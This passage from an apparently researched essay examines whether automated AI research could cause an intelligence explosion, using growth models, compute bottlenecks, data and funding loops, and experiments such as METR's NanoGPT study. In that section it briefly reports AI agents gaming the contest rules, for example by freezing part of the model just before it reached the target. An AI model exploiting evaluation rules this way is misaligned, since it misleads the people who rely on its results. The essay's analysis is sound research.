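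They put the chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years at about 20 percent. The first outcome doesn't necessarily require r to be above 1, because a big enough jump at the start could produce it even if progress then slowed down. The second depends strongly on how far software can improve. If the limit were a millionfold, an explosion would stop after six years' worth of progress, however high the returns.

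The distance to the limits is probably the weakest of these assumptions. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the brain, then having reviewers check the answers. In a comment on LessWrong, one of them called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely, but it could also make very small ones more likely if it extended downwards too. The 60 and 20 percent figures are best read as a summary of informed guesses, because no record of past progress shows how far software can improve.

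### More researchers or better ones

By the tenth doubling in the example, the labour explosion that Ord describes has given the laboratory 512 AI researchers, each exactly as able as the first.

Ord regards the result as "something of a lower bound", because a laboratory that can make its AI cheaper can also work on making it more intelligent. It would presumably divide its effort in whatever way produced the fastest progress, so the second option should not slow it down. This argument is good if the rest of the model is right. But if the true returns to efficiency research are lower than the model assumes, the second option might only make up for that error, and real progress could still be slower than the model predicts.

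Eth and Davidson try to account for intelligence with the same equation. They count an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's total research output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This works when a better researcher is worth some number of ordinary ones, but not when a better researcher can solve a problem that no number of ordinary ones could, as in Vinge's example of the dog that thinks for a thousand years.

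In Kortum's terms, adding researchers only means more draws from the same pool of ideas, while a more intelligent researcher might find a new pool. The software models don't include that possibility, and Ord calls the lack of a model of growing intelligence an important gap.

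## 2025 to 2026: Whether compute, experiments and data would hold it back

In the software-only models, more AI researchers mean faster progress even with a fixed stock of chips. But testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model, so a shortage of chips could hold up the research no matter how many researchers there are.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the general problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, machines perform some production tasks and people perform the rest. Growth depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. Engines and wheels are complements in a car, because extra engines can't make up for a missing wheel. When tasks are complements, the ones that nobody can automate determine long-run growth, however fast machines become at the others.

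Suppose a research project has ten steps that each take a month, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The project then takes one month instead of ten, and faster machines can't shorten it further unless they take over part of the tenth step. If they take over nine tenths of that step, the project becomes 100 times as fast as originally. The pace then depends on how quickly automation spreads to the remaining work.

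A shortage of chips is harder to overcome, because computing power is not a task that a smarter AI can learn to do. A laboratory has to use its chips better or buy more.

### A thousand times the researchers

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, a laboratory can work around a shortage of chips by thinking harder. If it is below 1, the shortage caps the laboratory's output. With equal weights on researchers (L) and experimental compute (E), which is computing power spent on testing ideas, the usual formula for research output is

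F = (½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = √(E × L). The table keeps E fixed at 1 and shows the factor by which output rises as the number of researchers grows.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 | just under 2 | 2 |

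The bottom row matches the earlier example of computers that take a year to manufacture, where faster thinking could at most double the pace of progress. Any σ below 1 imposes a ceiling, but at 0.9 the ceiling is 512 times the original output, which would be an enormous acceleration. Yudkowsky's guess that researchers who think a thousand times as fast would make progress 50 times as fast corresponds to a σ of about 1.1 in this formula.

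Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put such a formula into the growth equation. If AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, β, is 0.5, the returns to research, r, are 2, well above the threshold in the software-only models. With equal weights, the growth exponent p starts at 1 for any σ. As researchers multiply, p rises towards 1.5 if σ is above 1, stays at 1 if σ is 1, and falls towards 0.5 if σ is below 1. So even high returns to research would not sustain an acceleration if experiments and researchers were complements (σ below 1).

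With σ below 1, the exponent ends up at 1 − β, its value for a fixed human workforce. An explosion would then require discoveries to get easier as software improves. If they did, human researchers could have started an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Evidence from laboratory spending

There are good arguments both for σ being above 1 and for it being below 1. More researchers can choose experiments more carefully, design them better and try ideas on small models before using large ones. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers eventually need the compute to test it at large scale.

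Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies divide their spending between employees and compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy much more of it per employee if compute can easily replace people, and hardly any more if it can't. In a model where companies minimise their costs, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute.

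Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes chips and people strong substitutes. That estimate treats a unit of computing power as equally useful at all times, but the largest models have grown enormously and a realistic experiment now takes far more compute. When they instead counted how many experiments at the size of the largest models a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

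A hypothetical example shows how the same spending can support both answers. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 100 times as much per employee, σ is 2, because a tenfold change in relative price has produced a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to employees. If the largest training runs also grow 100-fold over the same years, one experiment at that size now costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the company runs as many per employee as before. Measured this way, σ is 0, because the ratio of experiments to employees has not changed with the price.

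Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the first estimate. If raw compute were the right thing to count, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. However, the second estimate relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments a company could run constant. A different fixed ratio wouldn't affect the estimate, but if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate could be badly wrong.

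Even the first estimate is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar in every check they ran, but σ falls to 0.89 in one that calculates compute prices differently. With equal weights, that value would cap research output at roughly 300 times its original level. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could also be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive.

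### Measuring it directly

In 2025 Anson Ho and Whitfill published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues have since outlined possible experiments. An AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AIs as researchers in place of extra people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

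The survey would probably not settle the question, even if the managers answered accurately. In the equal-weights formula, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 46 percent if σ is 2 and by 33 percent if σ is 0.5. No manager could reliably tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, output rises 4.3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, a difference that would be much easier to detect. An experiment with AI researchers could make changes this large, because running ten copies of a program is far easier than hiring ten times the staff.

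The experiments would also have to test whether better researchers need fewer or smaller trials, since the formula counts only the number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider researchers who can predict the results of a large training run from a run a thousandth of its size. The same chips can then run a thousand times as many useful experiments. If that factor stays constant, it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if smarter AI could learn from ever smaller runs, the supply of useful experiments would grow without new chips. This seems to me the most promising way around the bottleneck, but it works only if the important discoveries show up in small experiments.

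### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that many of the most important ones don't. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain piece by piece. They removed one improvement at a time from small models and measured how much more computing the models needed to reach the same result.

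The tested improvements fell far short of the total. All of them combined made training only 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. So the improvements partly overlapped, unlike the independent inventions that Moravec imagined. Adding published estimates for other techniques, including better data, raised the combined gain to about 76 times.

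Much of the missing progress depended on the size of the training run. From 2017, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM. In the small experiments, its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target performance rose. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that the switch alone gave a gain of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data gave another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

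The exact figures are uncertain because their models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they extrapolated the results to training runs many thousands of times as large. Small errors in the slope have large effects at that distance. Their total of 3,360-fold is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. But the two changes still account for most of the explained progress if the difference in slope is 25 percent larger or smaller than they measured.

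This affects the estimates of r. On the smallest computers considered, the same period of research produced about a 20-fold gain instead of a 3,360-fold one. On a logarithmic scale, that is 37 percent as much progress from the same research, so r would be about a third as high. But an automated laboratory would start at the larger scale of today's chips, so it would benefit immediately from any algorithm that works well at that scale. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, developers would still have gained about 77-fold from the switch to Transformers. They would have lost only the extra gains that came with larger training runs.

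A second consequence is that efficiency can appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues considered modern Transformers that all had the same design but were trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs get larger, but it doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers. Someone who extrapolated the 63 percent trend to a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would overestimate its progress, because the trend came from adding compute.

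Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple model of capability (C), algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (T):

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to a million adds nothing more. If the laboratory then doubles its training compute, capability rises fourfold to 40,000, because the laboratory can also use better algorithms that were already available. In this model, many AI researchers could invent algorithms decades ahead, and the laboratory would still need more chips to benefit from them.

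Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, which I find plausible. Developers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't rule this out, because they mostly tested improvements that the builders of large models had adopted. So we know past progress relied heavily on scale, but not how well a determined search for other kinds of progress would have done.

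Scale also makes good algorithms harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps a lot at full scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test. If many important methods are like this, researchers can't replace large experiments with small ones, and σ is probably low.

### Data

Some researchers think that measured progress in algorithms has mostly been progress in data. Beren Millidge made this claim in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues cite him. Developers now filter the text that models first learn from much more carefully, and they use specially prepared examples and exercises for later training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also says that most software progress may have come from better data.

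In September 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with those in public collections of training text. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole internet and used trained programs to pick out the most useful text. The better data contributed more than the better designs, but the article warns against concluding that work on model design mattered much less.

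There are two good reasons for this caution. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest improvement Gundlach and colleagues found. They also report that most of the older web collections in one large study differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, although that study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection. Better data has clearly mattered, but nobody has established that it accounts for most of the progress since 2012.

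Even if it does, data wouldn't necessarily stop the loop. Engineers had to work out how to filter web pages, and automated researchers could do the same kind of work. Their effect would depend on how much improvement remains. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the initial text is probably a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the data for later training, much of which consists of exercises in simulated environments. A programming environment, for example, gives the model a task and runs tests to check its solution. AI could help build many more of these environments.

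Programs can check work most easily in fields such as programming and mathematics. AI research is partly like this, because a program can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, so a self-improvement loop could generate much of the data it needs. Training for most other jobs is harder to automate, since a program can't easily check, for example, whether a manager handled a dispute well. A shortage of data is therefore a stronger reason to expect gains in only some fields than to expect none.

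Better algorithms might also learn more from the same data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and colleagues (2024) argued that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, in which case data would not become a bottleneck. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples. He thinks developers have mainly given them far more and better data. If he is right, AI would need large amounts of new data for each new field it enters, whereas a person can learn a new job from comparatively few examples.

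Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating. This seems more likely to hold for AI research than for work in general, because an AI lab can record its own experiments and try again within hours, while experiments in the physical world often take much longer.

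### Paying for more chips

All these bottlenecks are most serious when a laboratory's inputs stay fixed, but better AI earns more money, which can buy more chips and data. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled this as a network of sectors in which progress in one helps research in others. Better AI software can help engineers design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. A second kind of feedback loop runs through the economy, because higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

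An example with invented numbers shows how feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration could sustain one together. Suppose the software loop alone has a strength of 0.64, below the threshold of 1. Suppose also that one percent more capability raises AI revenue by 0.2 percent, which pays for 0.2 percent more of both training compute and data. If one percent more compute raises capability by 0.8 percent and one percent more data raises it by 0.4 percent, this adds 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.24 to the combined strength. If extra chips for research add another 0.16, the total is 1.04, which is above the threshold.

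In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of other research led to infinite growth within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't change this result if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough, just as the project with ten steps depended on how quickly AI could take over the last one. The simulation shows that fairly little automation outside software could be enough for such growth, but not that the automation will come quickly.

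According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the algorithmic loop may take perhaps a few months to transform the world, while the other loops may take 5 to 20 years. So if the algorithmic loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, one could still happen, but probably over years.

In the long run, the economic loop may be the more dependable of the two. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. They found that automating production would by itself greatly raise growth, since machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not be enough to cause it.

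### Limits on power, capital and total output

A loop that relies on buying chips would have to keep training compute growing at roughly its recent pace of about fourfold a year, or faster. Some obstacles are local. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in the Economist that opposition from residents led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Other obstacles, such as limited electricity supply and chip factory capacity, require slow construction to overcome.

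Money is also limited. If AI investment started at 1 percent of the world's output and tripled every year, it would exceed the world's entire output in a little over four years. Long before then, its growth would have to slow to roughly that of the economy, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster. Basil Halperin, an economist who worked with both Davidson and Cunningham, calls reaching this limit "running out of GDP".

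So far there is little sign that AI has raised total output enough to prevent this. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. They could easily be underestimating future AI, but a loop that runs through the whole economy needs a far larger effect than they expect.

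A loop within a single AI company needs less. The revenue of AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues regard it as obvious that some of this growth already pays for more compute. But investors still provide most of the money AI laboratories spend, which lets the laboratories buy chips before their revenue can cover the cost. A loss of investor confidence could therefore slow the loop even while the technology is improving.

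If spending stopped rising, compute would still grow as chips improved. Gundlach and colleagues take Moore's law to mean a 32-fold improvement over ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. In the extreme model with plenty of good algorithms, capability grows with the square of training compute. Capability would rise 16-fold a year if compute grew fourfold a year, but only twofold if compute grew 1.4-fold. Doubling every year would still multiply capability about a thousandfold in a decade, but progress would be steady and no longer accelerating.

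## 2025 to 2026: What self-improving systems have found and where their gains stopped

In 2025, AI systems began to find improvements to the software that trains and runs AI. Researchers could then give a system a budget and see what it found before it ran out of useful ideas, instead of inferring everything from the history of human research.

### Search guided by a score

Google's AlphaEvolve (2025), as described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. A language model picks some of the better programs and changes them. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, then scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats.

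Google used AlphaEvolve on its own systems, and *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) summarises the results. AlphaEvolve found a 23 percent speedup for an important kernel (a small program that runs directly on a chip) used in training Google's Gemini models. It also found a better rule for scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power. Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so the faster kernel is a small but real case of an AI making its successors cheaper to train.

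These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they add little to the pace of AI progress. A kernel that runs 23 percent faster finishes in 19 percent less time. If it accounted for 5 percent of a training run's time, the speedup would shorten the run by about 1 percent. Better algorithms have cut the cost of matching GPT-2 by about that much every four days.

People also did much of the thinking. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

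Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a simpler version in March 2026 with a project called autoresearch. An agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) edits the script that trains a small language model. It then trains the model for about five minutes on one chip and keeps the edit if the result is better. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried some 700 changes in about two days and found about 20 that worked together. These changes cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11 percent, or roughly 0.6 percent per change.

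Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, and he confirmed that they also improved nanochat, his training code. But most were small adjustments to existing settings, and some only changed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. He did not consider the work groundbreaking research "(yet)" and found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

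AlphaEvolve and autoresearch improved software other than their own. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) comes closer to self-improvement, because its coding agents modify the code that controls them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe it as a branching archive of agents. The system tests each new version on two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and uses the scores to choose which to keep. An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at rewriting itself, so one gain can lead to another.

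However, the agents rewrite only the code around the language model, such as its tools and instructions. The model itself and parts of the search process stay fixed. Better tools can bring out more of the model's ability, but only up to a limit, and raising that limit much further usually takes more training.

Most of the experiments from these two years show how far one particular model could get before its gains stopped, but not whether a model trained with the improvements would get further. A partial exception is TTT-Discover (2026), which keeps training its model while the model works on a problem. Its version of a kernel used in AlphaFold was more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task thought its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, "but executed better".

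The Darwin Gödel Machine also used benchmark scores to judge which changes helped. Kirgis and colleagues tried to improve an agent without such a score by giving Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, the records of failed trial runs and asking it to fix the agent's code. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped one rule for another, but did not solve the main problems. This was only one attempt, but it suggests that self-improvement is much harder without a reliable measure of whether each change helps.

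### 82 records and six AI models

The NanoGPT speedrun provides the best comparison between human and AI improvements. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the 82 records set between May 2024 and April 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

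People set nearly all of these records. In an earlier note, METR (2026) counted four in which an AI agent shared the credit with a person. None of the four contained a deep new idea, but neither did many of the recent human records. One agent noticed that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a mistake people had missed for months.

To find out what the human improvements had cost, METR interviewed two of the most successful contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record. Starting with the 19th record, in January 2025, each 1 percent cut in training time took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. Earlier gains cost only about $200 per percent because contributors mostly used techniques that others had already invented. These figures are rough because the AI's estimates were a poor match for the contributors' own, and neither included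 the work of the researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

Surprisingly, the research effort needed for a 1 percent gain then stayed about the same while training became twice as fast. In Jones's equation, this gives a β of about zero, which would mean that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contributors told METR that good ideas were becoming scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it.

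One of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. This is some evidence that thought can replace computing power, but only for a very small model that trains in minutes.

METR then gave six AI models the code from record 78, which trained the language model in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. The first results overstated the gains, because training times vary by chance and an agent that keeps the best of many runs will keep some lucky ones. When METR repeated the tests, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 had a gain of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent.

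At the human rate, 1.5 percent is about 24 hours of work. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which a model stops being better value than people, and estimates it at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed $10,000 for each 1 percent, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced some 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings, though the maintainer admired its overhaul of the code that feeds text to the chips. Other changes exploited the rules, for instance by freezing part of the language model just before it reached the target.

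The agents may have wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most runs' costs. METR thinks a more economical setup would have reached the same gains sooner but probably not gone much further. There are better reasons to expect more from AI in future contests: stronger models have come out since, the starting code already contained some AI improvements, and METR did not test people and agents working together.

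### Why Anthropic measured a 52-fold gain

The NanoGPT results seem to conflict with a much larger gain reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

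The starting points explain most of the difference. If a person can make the code four times as fast in four to eight hours, each 1 percent cut in running time takes about two to three and a half minutes on average. In the later part of the speedrun, a 1 percent cut took 16 hours. Anthropic's code therefore contained many easy improvements, while METR's agents started after people had spent two years making them. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world gain in training speed.

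When a test starts from old code, models can also improve it by remembering later work instead of inventing something. METR first had some agents start from the code for the 12th NanoGPT record, set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used techniques from later records, so METR excluded these runs from its main results. Models may likewise remember published techniques that help with Anthropic's task.

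Even so, the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold on the same task is strong evidence that the models got much better at this kind of work. AI companies probably keep writing new programs that nobody has optimised yet, but their engineers have presumably worked hard on the programs that use the most computing power. An agent could save a great deal of time on the new programs and improve the already optimised ones only slightly.

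### Research without a clear measure

Optimising code is only part of AI research. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing.

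The agents proposed and designed all the experiments themselves, which goes well beyond adjusting settings. But people had chosen the problem and the score. The agents' solution worked very well on the test but did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so it only partly answered the question behind the test.

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score and gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in data tables that could mislead an AI model. Claude had six days for each question, $3,000 for its running costs and additional chips for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed Claude's papers as if for the conference.

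They gave one paper 2 points out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Engineering problems did not cause the rejections. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help with only one software fault. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

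The agents' first ideas were good too, and both reviewers recognised some of their own early approaches among them. But when an idea failed, the agents gave it up too soon, after testing it only on small samples of artificial or hand-picked data, and moved on to something less ambitious. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of the reviewers, noticed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

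An AI reviewer built into the setup kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by qualifying their claims instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their main obstacle was not knowing what to do with a failed idea, rather than a lack of starting ideas or money. This matters for the claim of unlimited inventiveness because most new ideas fail.

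Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found better data and used its whole budget in about two days, but otherwise failed in much the same way. Neither model had the months that the human authors spent on their papers, though Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped.

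Anthropic argues that AI research rarely depends on brilliant new ideas, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun partly supports this. METR classified the first 77 records and found that shallow and moderately deep changes had made training about 21 times as fast, while deeper changes had sped it up by a further factor of only about 1.5.

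But many of the shallow changes used something difficult that others had invented. For example, one contributor made training 30 percent faster by switching to FlexAttention, a new software library that others had built. By METR's count, ideas imported from elsewhere produced a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing ideas a 3-fold gain, and ideas invented in the contest a 1.6-fold gain. An AI that made only shallow changes could therefore progress quickly as long as others kept supplying deeper ideas.

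### Apples out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty explain why agents start fast and then stall by comparing research to picking apples. A robot is cheap and quick, but it can reach only the lower branches. People are slower and can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the robot, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The part before the plus sign covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the rest covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

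Suppose the robot can reach only the low apples, which are 40 percent of the total, and each $1,000 spent on it picks 63 percent of the remaining low apples. The same money spent on people picks about 10 percent of all remaining apples, high or low.

| Amount spent | Robot alone has picked | People alone have picked |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
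| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

People overtake the robot just after $5,000, which is the robot's expenditure horizon. Running the robot for twice as long, or buying a second one of the same height, adds almost nothing. With these numbers, the best plan is to spend about the first $1,800 on the robot and the rest on people. People then clear the remaining apples at the same percentage rate as before, so the robot gives research a one-time push but doesn't permanently raise its pace.

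This fits the older models in the NanoGPT study, which soon stopped finding improvements. It fits the newer ones less well, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars. Their returns on each extra dollar still fell steeply, but this looks more like improvements getting gradually harder to find than like a fixed limit.

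The apple-picking model puts the limit in the agent. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect have a different cause, which lies in the thing the agent is trying to improve. Training an AI involves several necessary processes, and their costs add up. With two processes, overall efficiency A depends on their separate efficiencies, A₁ and A₂, as follows:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each of the two processes costs $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making it a hundred times as efficient lowers the total only to $50.5 million, and no improvement to that process alone can bring it below $50 million.

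The feedback also weakens as the process becomes more efficient. At the start, making the process 1 percent more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement adds only 0.09 percent, and after the hundredfold gain only 0.01 percent. An AI could therefore keep making excellent discoveries about this process that would hardly help to build a better AI.

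A process can also have little room to improve, like a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as with code that runs a finished model, and least where it takes many, as with new model designs.

A new generation of models could start another spurt. In an extended version of the apple-picking model, each generation of the robot picks every apple within its reach, and the robot grows taller as it and the people around it pick more. Suppose an extra 10 centimetres of height lets the robot reach enough new apples to make the next one 8 centimetres taller. The gain after that is 6.4 centimetres, and total growth levels off at 50 centimetres. If the extra 10 centimetres led to 12 instead, each gain would be larger than the last as long as the branches stayed equally full.

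Newer models clearly get better results, both on Anthropic's task and in the NanoGPT study. But their developers also relied on human researchers and much more computing power to build them. Nobody has yet measured how much of the improvement came from ideas that earlier models found.

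## 2026: The time each round takes and the ceilings on capability

Every new generation of AI takes time to design, train and test. The growth equation leaves this time out because it treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately speeding up the next. In August 2026 Ord worked out what changes when improvement comes in separate rounds. Growth that overtakes every exponential remains quite possible, but growth that reaches infinity at a finite date becomes much harder to achieve.

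### A test for infinity

Ord begins with a more general equation,

dA/dt = f(A)

in which f is any rule that gives the speed of improvement at each level of A. At a speed of f(A), a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the total

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at time t* if this integral converges to a finite total, and stays finite at every date if the total has no limit. The speed must also stay above zero at every level of A, or growth would stop.

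When f is a power of A, the integral converges for every exponent above 1, so any growth that overtakes every exponential also reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is specific to powers. The table gives the time each doubling takes under three equations, all starting at A = 2. Logarithms are natural.

| Speed of improvement | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | All doublings together |
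|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | no limit |
| A log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.10 | no limit |
| A (log A)² | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.44 |

In the middle row, which is Kurzweil's equation, each doubling is faster than the last and growth overtakes every exponential. But the doublings don't get shorter quickly enough for A to reach infinity in a finite time. A thousand of them take 6.9 units of time and a million take 13.8. If the logarithm in the equation were squared, the total time for all the doublings would be finite, and A would reach infinity.

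Nobody could carry out this test on a real AI, because it depends on f at every level up to infinity. Suppose that f(A) = A until A reaches a million, and that the speed then grows with the square of A. An observer who started at A = 1 would see ordinary exponential growth for 13.8 units of time, and A would reach infinity one unit later. An early acceleration can also die out. Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as only limited evidence of an explosion. He suggests also watching how the exponent changes and how far the rounds can shorten.

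### Rounds that take time

Ord calls the time taken by each round of the loop the "generation time". If it is constant, the total gain by any date is finite, whatever rule the gains follow, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount.

Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. Under the continuous equation, A reaches infinity at time 1. If A instead increases by A² once per unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The next value is above ten trillion, but every value is finite.

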